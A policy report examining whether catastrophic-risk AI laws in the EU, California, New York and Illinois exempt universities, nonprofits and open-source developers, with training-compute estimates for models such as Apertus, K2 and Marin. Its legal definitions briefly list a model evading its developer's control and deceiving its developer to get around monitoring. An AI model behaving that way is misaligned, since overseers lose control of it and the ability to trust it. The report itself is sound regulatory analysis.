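# Exemptions for academic, nonprofit and open-source developers in catastrophic-risk AI rules

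## What do catastrophic-risk AI rules require, and what kinds of exemption are there?

Catastrophic-risk AI rules are laws that put safety duties on whoever trains the most powerful general-purpose AI models. They address a few extreme harms, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no human in charge. The European Union regulates these models under its AI Act, and California (September 2025), New York (December 2025) and Illinois (July 2026) have passed their own laws. Large companies are the obvious targets, but universities, nonprofits and volunteer projects also train general-purpose models, and many publish them for anyone to download. Each legislature has therefore had to decide whether to exempt them.

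Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a common template for the California, New York and Illinois laws. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed a rewritten version of the state's act in March 2026 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. AGORA's archive copy of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define catastrophic risk in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological,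 radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere. The EU's term, systemic risk, is broader and includes harm to public health, fundamental rights and society at large.

### Training compute as the trigger

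Laws of this kind usually use a threshold to determine which developers they cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, describes a threshold as a set value of some measurable quantity, above which developers face more scrutiny. All four laws measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations. They define a general-purpose model above it as a frontier model, and a person who has trained or begun to train one as a frontier developer. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model above 10^25 operations is a systemic-risk model, the Act's top tier.

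*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI data centres. At its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Training a frontier model would therefore take about 10,000 A100s a year, and longer in practice, because chips run below their rated speed during training. Newer chips are several times faster.

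Heim and Koessler begin their case for using training compute as a regulatory trigger with scaling laws, the observed pattern that more training compute lowers a model's prediction error. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more potential for harm. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold usually ends up with a weaker model, which partly discourages evasion. A cloud provider could confirm the compute figure without seeing the model.

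Their remaining reason, that compute tracks cost, matters most for exemptions. A high threshold spares developers with little money, even if the rule doesn't mention universities or charities. This works only if whoever trains the model also pays for the computing, which isn't the case with public supercomputers or donated cloud time. California's law itself provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would be set up within the University of California if possible.

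Academic projects more often involve fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which these laws mostly don't cover. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power it has used or intends to use, so a lab that lightly adapts someone else's frontier model does not appear to qualify. The European Commission treats a developer who modifies a model as a new provider only when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The exemption question therefore concerns developers who train models on a very large scale themselves.

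For those developers, the states count the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler favored counting only the main run because later stages usually added around 1% to it. That figure is now outdated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that reasoning models undergo large-scale reinforcement learning after the main run, and that a law that excluded it would leave out much of what makes them capable.

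Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for danger. They would use it as an initial filter to flag models for regulators, and let tests of each model decide which precautions the developer must take. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold over time, but raising it would keep poorer developers below it as computing gets cheaper.

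A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that 2 publicly available models exceeded 10^26 operations in April 2025 and about 30 exceeded 10^25. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 was 81 models above 10^26 (range 45 to 148) and 165 above 10^25 (range 103 to 306). If these forecasts are roughly right, covered developers will no longer be just a handful of rich companies. California has partly planned for this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must take into account input from academics and the open-source community.

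Whoever sets the threshold, regulators mostly accept developers' figures without checking them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing thresholds rely on self-reported figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 three European civil society groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including those about compute.

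### The usual duties

The state laws impose some duties on every frontier developer and others only on large frontier developers. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | What it involves | Who owes it in the three states |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review yearly a document on how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers |
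| Release report | Publish basic facts about a model when deploying it, such as its intended uses and any restrictions | Every frontier developer; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Incident reporting | Notify the state within 15 days in California, or 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Every frontier developer |
| Outside audit | Hire an independent party each year to check compliance | Large frontier developers in Illinois, from 2028 |
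| Protection of weights | Set out, in the framework, cybersecurity practices that keep unreleased weights from theft or tampering | Large frontier developers |

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Reportable incidents include theft of the weights or loss of control of the model, if either leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The audit is the newest requirement, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single it out as going beyond the laws in California and New York.

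Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have light obligations. Their release reports need only give a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and output formats, the intended uses and any conditions on use. They must also report incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In California, they must not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. The civil penalties in the California and New York acts, up to $1 million for a first violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

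All three acts define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so posting weights online counts as deployment and triggers the release report. The duty to protect weights covers only unreleased weights, so for an open release it applies during training and testing and ends when the weights are posted.

The EU imposes two layers of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also notify the European Commission, run adversarial tests on the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. Most of these duties match those on the American list. The counterpart to the published framework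 is the Safety and Security Framework, which a provider writes under the Code of Practice, one accepted route to compliance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that this document must also name who inside the organisation holds which responsibility for risk. Enforcement is tougher than in the states. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

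### Open-weight, open-source and noncommercial

People who argue for exemptions often don't distinguish "open" AI from "academic" AI. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. An open-source model also comes with a free licence to use, study, change and share it. If the licence forbids commercial use, the model is open-weight but not open-source.

People disagree about what a developer must disclose, besides the weights, for a model to count as open source. Article 53(2) of the AI Act, quoted in Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), requires public weights and information on the model's architecture and use. inno3's *Open Source and AI* calls this a minimalist definition because it doesn't guarantee access to the training data or a practical chance of reproducing the model. Stricter definitions also require the code and information about the data.

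A "noncommercial" developer is a university, public research body, nonprofit or volunteer project that does not train models for profit. Such a developer may or may not release its model openly. A university can keep its model on its own servers, while a company can publish its weights to attract customers for other services. An exemption for open release would help that company but not the university, and an exemption for universities would do the opposite.

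Lacking a profit motive does not by itself exempt a developer from these laws. The EU's definition of a provider, quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, includes public authorities and covers models placed on the market "whether for payment or free of charge". New York and Illinois define a "person" to include nongovernmental organisations of any kind. A nonprofit that trains a frontier model is therefore covered unless another clause exempts it.

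### Four ways to leave a developer out

A **status exemption** depends on who the developer is. The New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are engaging in academic research on AI models, so their exemption also depends on what they are doing. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York research institutions, with no such condition. California has no equivalent clause, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

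Eligibility for a **research exemption** depends on the activity. The AI Act does not apply to models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The exemption is meant to respect freedom of science, according to *Recital 25* of the Act's preamble, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Corporate laboratories and universities can both qualify, and either can lose the exemption by using the model for another purpose.

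An **open-source exemption** depends on how the model is released. The AI Act exempts providers of qualifying open-source models from the documentation duties, and those based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Neither exemption applies to systemic-risk models.

The indirect way to exempt developers is a **revenue or cost threshold**, which leaves them out without naming any type of institution. The states use a revenue threshold of $500 million, while SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a training cost of $100 million. Revenue is a measure of the whole developer, and a university can have plenty of it without earning any from AI. When the threshold is the cost of a training run, the result for a developer with donated computing depends on whether the law counts the market price or the amount paid.

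These exemptions also differ in how many requirements they remove. New York's clause exempts the developers it covers from the whole act. The EU's open-source exemption removes some paperwork, but developers still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. Developers below the states' revenue threshold are exempt from the framework requirement and, in Illinois, the audit, but they must still report incidents.

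Two hypothetical developers show how the exemptions differ. Developer A is a private university with $5 billion in yearly revenue, and Developer B is a standalone nonprofit with $30 million. Each uses donated public compute to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, roughly a year's work for 20,000 A100s at their rated speed, and releases the weights under a free licence. The models could be identical, and both are at twice the states' compute threshold and twenty times the EU's. An exemption based only on open-source release would treat both developers alike. An exemption for universities would cover A but not B, while the $500 million revenue threshold would apply the heavier duties only to A.

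## Do universities and nonprofits train models large enough to be covered?

Universities and nonprofits have not yet trained models large enough to be covered, judging by the figures developers have published. The largest general-purpose model from a university, public research body or nonprofit used about two-thirds of the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would have needed about 15 times as much computing to reach the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. One large grant of computing time could therefore take such a developer past the EU threshold, but probably not the state one.

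### How to estimate training compute

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from two numbers that developers often disclose:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (also called weights), and D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a technical report from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), credits the formula to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the next token takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more.

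Apertus is a good example to work through. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives the project's own estimate as 6.74 × 10^24, which is 7% higher than the formula's result. The formula leaves out some computation, including the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, so a careful count is usually higher. A developer whose quick estimate was 9.5 × 10^24 could therefore exceed the EU's threshold on a full count.

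Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on any one token. *UberWeb* (2026) explains that N should be the number of active parameters for these models, not the total. A model's total size can therefore be a misleading guide to its training compute. Marin 535B, a nonprofit model from 2026, has 535 billion parameters but uses 23 billion per token, and training it took well under half the compute of Apertus.

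The formula also leaves out the computing used to generate text, whether for reinforcement learning or as synthetic training data. The omission looks small for noncommercial models so far. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. The developers fine-tuned the largest on 330 billion tokens, which adds about 2% to the total, and the reinforcement learning took under five days. They also generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Generating a token takes only about 2 operations per active parameter, so a model with 30 billion active parameters would have used around 6 × 10^23 operations to write all of that text. That is noticeable, but not enough to bring any of the K2 models near 10^25.

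### The largest noncommercial models

The table applies the formula to the main noncommercial models. The K2 figures come from *K2-Horizon* and its predecessor, *K2-V2* (2025). The figures for the two Marin models come from the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) and Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026). The table also includes BLOOM, from a volunteer collaboration called BigScience, as a comparison from 2022.

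| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^25 | Increase needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss universities and supercomputing centre | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 16 times |
| K2-V2 (2025) | MBZUAI | 70 billion | 12.25 trillion | 5.1 × 10^24 | 51% | 19 times |
| K2-Horizon 32B (2026) | MBZUAI | 32.2 billion | 22 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% | 24 times |
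| Marin 535B (2026) | Open Athena | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 40 times |
| K2-Horizon 375B (2026) | MBZUAI | 23.6 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24% | 42 times |
| Marin 32B (2025) | Marin project | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% | 81 times |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | Ai2 | 32 billion | just under 6 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11% | about 90 times |
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4% | about 260 times |

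Noncommercial training compute grew about sixteenfold between BLOOM and Apertus but has not grown since. The new flagship models of 2026 have far more total parameters than Apertus, but they are mixture-of-experts models and took less than half as much compute to train.

These models are not weaker as a result. *K2-Horizon* compares the 375-billion-parameter model with four open-weight models released around the same time, most of them larger. The model came first or second on most tests of coding and of multi-step work with software tools, and fell behind mainly in expert-level science. The Marin project allows a cleaner comparison because it made both of the models being compared. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer 2026) reports that Snowball, a smaller Marin model from 2026, beat Marin 32B on the tests used at Marin 32B's launch, with about a tenth of the compute. The tests compared the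 base versions of both models, so later fine-tuning doesn't explain the result.

This is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the table. A noncommercial developer can make its models considerably more capable without getting closer to a compute threshold, and a law that relies on the threshold alone will treat those models no differently than before.

The teams behind these models vary widely in size. Apertus had dozens of contributors as well as the supercomputing centre's engineers. On most days a single person kept the Marin 32B run going, according to the Google Open Source Blog. The Marin project then grew from one full-time employee to ten in about a year, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). Presumably none of the ten is a compliance officer, so if a project like this crossed a threshold, even modest paperwork would take up a noticeable share of its staff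 time.

Marin also shows that a developer with little money can obtain a lot of computing through donations. The project began at Stanford in 2024 and trained its earlier models on chips that Google donated. Its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a nonprofit. The charitable foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife donated the computing for Marin 535B, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Open Athena adds that most academic labs, and even most companies, could not train at this scale without such a gift.

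Ai2 may train the next model worth watching. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes new training software that Ai2 built to handle mixtures of experts with around a trillion parameters and is using for the next generation of Olmo. A trillion parameters would not by itself put a model over the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. A model trained on 18 trillion tokens would need about 93 billion active parameters to reach it, four times as many as Marin 535B has.

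### What public supercomputers could do

Even if nobody has crossed the thresholds yet, academics could do so if the machines open to them are big enough. A machine with 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second (roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 and GH200), would perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second if the chips achieved 40% of their rated speed. Chips fall short of that speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The machine would reach 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, and 10^26 in about 290 days.

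The 40% assumption is realistic for a well-run project. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 43% for Ai2's 7-billion-parameter model and 41% for its 32-billion-parameter model. The table applies the same assumptions to real machines.

| Machine | Chips | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
| Alps, Switzerland: the whole GH200 section | 10,752 | 27 days | 9 months |
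| Alps: the part set aside for AI | about 6,000 | 48 days | 16 months |
| Alps: the most that Apertus used at once | 4,096 | 71 days | 23 months |
| Empire AI's first machine, New York | 96 | 8 years | over 80 years |

Europe already has public machines that, at their rated speed, could train a systemic-risk model in weeks and a frontier model in months, though actual training would take longer. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the main Apertus run at around 6 million chip-hours. Dividing their compute estimate by that figure gives about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, or 31% of the rated speed. At that pace, all of Alps would need 35 days to reach 10^25 operations and more than 11 months to reach 10^26.

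No single project gets the whole machine for 11 months. Alps also serves weather, climate and other scientific research, and Apertus ran on a grant of computing time. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when a large AI project shared the machine with these other users. Preparing the training text overloaded the shared storage and temporarily reduced other researchers' access to it. Large-scale web crawling from the centre looked enough like a cyberattack to trigger alarms at outside internet providers. Engineers helped the project meet its release deadline by moving chips from one group of users to another, which they had to do by hand.

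The computing centre's limit on job length was another obstacle. Hernández-Cano and colleagues explain that the centre raised the limit to 48 hours, and that each job saved its progress and queued the next one. The run lasted about three months. At the same pace, a run to 10^26 operations would take more than three and a half years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre, is more than twice the size of Alps. Researchers get time on it through competitive European and German calls, which divide that time among many fields. Reserving the whole machine for one language model for four months would require a political decision rather than an ordinary grant. Governments do make such decisions, as when the Swiss gave Apertus up to 38% of the GH200 chips in Alps.

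American public computing programs are less likely to produce a covered model. Empire AI, the consortium that New York's act exempts by name, serves its member institutions and opened with 96 H100 chips. It has since planned a larger system with a few hundred newer chips. If there were 300 of them, each 2.5 times as fast, they would have to run nonstop for about a year to reach even the EU's threshold. The National AI Research Resource pilot, which the US National Science Foundation launched in 2024, awards researchers time on existing government and university machines, or cloud credits from companies, one project at a time. These awards suit experiments and fine-tuning far better than training a frontier model from scratch.

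For an American nonprofit, philanthropy currently looks like the more likely route. According to Dial, Marin had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips from mid-July 2026 and budgeted about 80 days for the training itself. At that pace, the same chips would have taken almost 11 months to reach 10^25 operations and nearly nine years to reach 10^26. Reaching 10^26 in 80 days would have required about 31,000 chips. Paying for that many would be an enormous gift, but a single very rich donor could afford it.

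More chips are not quite enough, because a developer also has to use them effectively. Using 10^26 operations to train a model the size of Apertus would take about 240 trillion tokens, 16 times the text Apertus was actually trained on. It would make more sense to train a much larger model, perhaps one with 400 billion active parameters on 42 trillion tokens, but larger models bring new engineering problems. Marin has prepared for some of these problems by training a series of small models. Hall writes that Marin's researchers can use them to predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. That lowers the risk of spending a huge donation on a run that fails.

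### Companies train the leading open models

The most capable open-weight models come from companies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the best open-weight model and Amazon's Ergo as the best American one. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Paris company Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. Noncommercial developers are behind these companies. Feuer places Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

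NVIDIA lists Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's largest open-weight model, at 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active. By the 6ND formula, training it would pass 10^25 operations after about 17.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained several models in its earlier Qwen3 series on 36 trillion tokens, according to *UberWeb*. Training Qwen3.8-Max on that many would take about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of the states'. Reaching 10^26 would have taken about 175 trillion tokens, unless Alibaba used a great deal of compute for reinforcement learning.

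An exemption based on open release alone would therefore first benefit companies that publish large models, and would benefit them most under the EU's lower threshold. Even a leading open-weight model may fall below the states' threshold and so need no exemption. An exemption limited to universities and nonprofits would currently excuse no known model under either threshold.

### When could noncommercial developers cross the thresholds?

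*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts totals for 2028 across all developers. The researchers started from the world's computing hardware, estimated how much computing will be available for AI and how much of that will go to training, and then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They found that the number of models above any fixed threshold grows faster each year.

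The exact numbers may be off. The pattern comes from a database of notable models, which leaves many others out, so the researchers regard their median forecasts as closer to a lower bound. The data also end in 2023, before developers began spending heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning models. The direction and rough scale still seem right.

Very little of this growth has come from noncommercial developers. About 30 models had passed 10^25 by April 2025, and more than a year and a half later, no model in the table above has done so. Companies can pay for more computing out of revenue or investment, while a university consortium mostly has to wait for a new grant, a new machine or cheaper chips.

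If the chips used for Apertus could be rented cheaply, at $2 an hour, the 6 million hours of its main run would cost roughly $12 million. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $18 million and one of 10^26 about $180 million. Many universities and charities could raise $18 million for a flagship project, but very few could raise $180 million for a single model.

If the cost of an operation halves every two and a half years, roughly the historical pace for AI chips, a project that spent $12 million in 2025 could reach 10^25 operations for the same money by early 2027. It would reach 10^26 in about 2035, or in about 2030 if it also doubled its budget every two and a half years. The Marin run is reasonably consistent with this pace. Its GB200 chips did about 50% more useful work per hour than the GH200s used for Apertus, although newer chips also cost more to rent.

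Better training methods, by contrast, let a team reach a given model quality with much less compute than before. Hall reports that one of Marin's mixture-of-experts recipes was 6.7 times as efficient in theory as the project's earlier design, and 3.6 times as efficient on the chips it actually used. But most teams want the best model they can train, and will probably use the saved compute for a more ambitious one.

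Noncommercial developers are a practical problem for the EU over the next few years. A follow-up to Apertus with 60% more compute would be large enough to be covered, and the Alps supercomputer could supply that compute today. In California, New York and Illinois, the question will probably stay hypothetical until around 2030, unless a government gives one project most of a national supercomputer or a donor provides tens of thousands of chips.

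## Why does the EU AI Act withhold its open-source exemption from systemic-risk models?

The EU AI Act withholds the exemption from systemic-risk models because openness replaces only some of what the Act requires. A developer who publishes a model has already disclosed some of the information the Act's paperwork covers, so lawmakers dropped part of that paperwork. But publishing a model does not test it for dangerous abilities or reduce its risks, which are the main duties for systemic-risk models. This reasoning is mostly sound, though it doesn't explain the whole rule. If a successor to Apertus crossed 10^25 training operations, its developers would have to meet the full list of duties instead of only producing two modest documents.

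### What the exemption covers

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as it stood on July 27, 2026, sets four basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from two of them, the duties to prepare technical documentation for regulators and to give information to businesses that build on the model. Article 54(6), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also exempts their providers from appointing an authorised representative in the EU, whose tasks include keeping the technical documentation available to regulators for ten years.

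Both provisions end with the same limit, which in Article 53(2) reads, "This exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks."

| Duty | Open-source model below the top tier | Open-source systemic-risk model | What publishing the model contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Excused | Owed | Weights and architecture, but not necessarily the training process or energy use |
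| Information for businesses building on the model | Excused | Owed | Much of it |
| EU representative, for providers based elsewhere | Excused | Owed | Nothing |
| Copyright policy | Owed | Owed | Nothing |
| Summary of training content | Owed | Owed | Nothing, unless the developer also describes its data |
| Notice to the Commission | Not required | Owed | Nothing |
| Model evaluation and adversarial testing | Not required | Owed | Outsiders can run their own tests after release |
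| Assessing and reducing systemic risk | Not required | Owed | Little by itself |
| Serious-incident reporting | Not required | Owed | Little by itself |
| Cybersecurity | Not required | Owed | Theft of the weights stops mattering after release |

The copyright and training-summary duties still apply to open-source models because, according to *Recital 104* in the Act's explanatory preamble, an open licence reveals little about the training data and doesn't show how the developer complied with copyright law.

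Even the lightest duties apply only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a rough threshold of 10^23 training operations for models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video. The Commission raised the threshold to this level after a public consultation. It decided that several of its earlier examples below 10^23 were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover, because academic groups and nonprofits had trained them purely for research. The higher threshold excludes small academic models, but every noncommercial model in the previous section's table exceeds it, including BLOOM from 2022.

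Other open-source software gets broader relief. The European Commission's *Recital 89* would spare people who publish open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose models, from duties towards the businesses that use them. The Act separately exempts open-source AI systems (finished applications), but Orrick calls this exemption surprisingly limited because it doesn't cover prohibited or high-risk uses.

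### Which models count as open source?

The Commission published the guidelines on July 18, 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A qualifying licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If any of these rights is missing, the exemption fails. According to the European Commission, a licence doesn't qualify if it:

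- allows only research or noncommercial use;
- forbids redistribution;
- requires extra permission above a certain number of users;
- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Under the research-only rule, a university team that restricted its model to researchers to limit misuse would have more paperwork than a team that let everyone use it. The guidelines do allow a developer to verify users' identities before giving them access, provided that it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The licence can also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate. This seems to conflict with another passage, which permits no restrictions on use except those that ensure attribution and sharing on similar terms. A developer who relies on a safety clause therefore takes some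 legal risk.

A developer must publish information on the model's use that covers at least its inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a business needs to build it into a product.

The model must also be free in a broader sense than having no price. The European Commission's *Recital 103* denies the exemption to components that a developer monetises, "including through the provision of technical support or other services". Read literally, this could disqualify almost any company with a business built around its open model. The guidelines take a much narrower view:

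| Keeps the exemption | Loses the exemption |
|---|---|
| Optional paid support | Support that users must buy to get access |
| A premium version with more features, if the open one remains free and usable | Free academic use but paid commercial use |
| Paid services unrelated to the open licence | Hosting the model only on a site that charges for access or shows paid advertising |
| Posting the model on an open repository | Requiring users' personal data for anything except security |

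This test depends on the terms of release, not the developer's motives. A university loses the exemption if it gives its model to researchers but charges companies a fee to fund the next one, while a company that gives away a basic model to sell a better version keeps it. The EU's exemption therefore can't replace one aimed at noncommercial developers.

### When does someone who modifies a model become its provider?

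Most academic work on large models starts from someone else's weights, so the rule for modifications matters more to universities than the licence conditions. The European Commission uses a threshold of a third of the original training compute as a rough test for whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

Becoming the provider of a systemic-risk model by modifying it takes a lot of computing. The previous section estimated that Qwen3.8-Max took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so a university would have to use a third of that, about 6.7 × 10^24 more, to modify it. That is roughly as much as all of Apertus's training took. If the university couldn't find out or estimate the original figure, it would use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

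A developer who modifies a model enough to count as its new provider must supply documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary for the modification only. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the new provider takes on all the duties that apply to systemic-risk models.

A project can also cross 10^25 operations by building on a smaller model. Under the guidelines, the total includes the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. If another team trained Apertus further with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, the total would be just above 10^25. The team would also have used almost half of Apertus's original compute, more than enough to become the provider of the new model.

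### What happens above 10^25 operations?

The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The guidelines require a provider to count the computing used for the main training run, for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, even data it later discards. They exclude the computing used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which gives open projects a small advantage. MBZUAI, for example, could leave out the roughly 6 × 10^23 operations used to generate K2-Horizon's synthetic text if it published that text. Estimates may be off by 30%, so a developer who expects to stay under the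 threshold must keep monitoring the total.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so they may have to give notice before training begins. In a research consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider, though the Commission decides case by case. The consortium therefore needs someone to take on the provider's role before training starts.

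The provider can argue in its notification that the model should not be in the top tier, but it bears the burden of proof. The European Commission advises it to submit benchmark results or forecasts, along with details of the model's design and training. The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time and considers how far it exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to keep a model out of the top tier, because it regards them as a way of meeting that tier's duties.

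This procedure could help a noncommercial developer more than any open-source clause. A new Apertus trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations would barely exceed a threshold that many models have already passed. If its test results fell well below those of the leading commercial models, the university would have a good case that it lacked high-impact capabilities. However, a small training run doesn't guarantee that a model lacks such capabilities, as K2-Horizon's strong coding results show.

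A provider that contests the classification must still meet the duties until the Commission tells it that it accepts the arguments, so a university would have to comply in the meantime or postpone its release. If the university succeeds, it must notify the Commission again when the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

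artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four safety duties for systemic-risk models: evaluation with state-of-the-art methods, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. These duties apply whether or not the public can download the model.

The guidelines apply risk assessment to the model's whole life, from the start of the main training run through its use. This is harder for an open developer, because it may not know who is using a downloaded model, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and change the safeguards. Most of an open developer's opportunities to reduce risk therefore come before release.

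### How lawmakers arrived at this rule

The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems according to their use. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose models, as Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains.

Neither the Council nor Parliament initially exempted large open models. The Council's position of December 2022 covered general-purpose systems "including as open source software", but exempted small and medium-sized companies. Parliament's position of June 2023 exempted many open-source components but not foundation models, its term for what became general-purpose AI models. Their providers would have had to identify and reduce risks, involve independent experts, write documentation and register the model in an EU database, whatever the licence. Parliament's position had no separate tier for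 the largest models, so a university with a fairly small open model could have faced much of what now applies only above 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute.

In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future objected to this breadth in a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They asked lawmakers to clarify that posting components in a public repository doesn't trigger the Act, and to allow limited real-world testing under the research exemption. For foundation models, they asked for proportionate requirements that took account of open development, but did not ask for every open model to be exempt.

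In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy went further and proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. They were worried about European companies, including Mistral, which was already publishing its model weights. The next month, Parliament and the Council agreed to keep binding rules but split models into two tiers. Open-source developers got relief in the lower tier, while the rules for the upper tier followed Parliament's view that an open-source licence shouldn't excuse developers from safety work.

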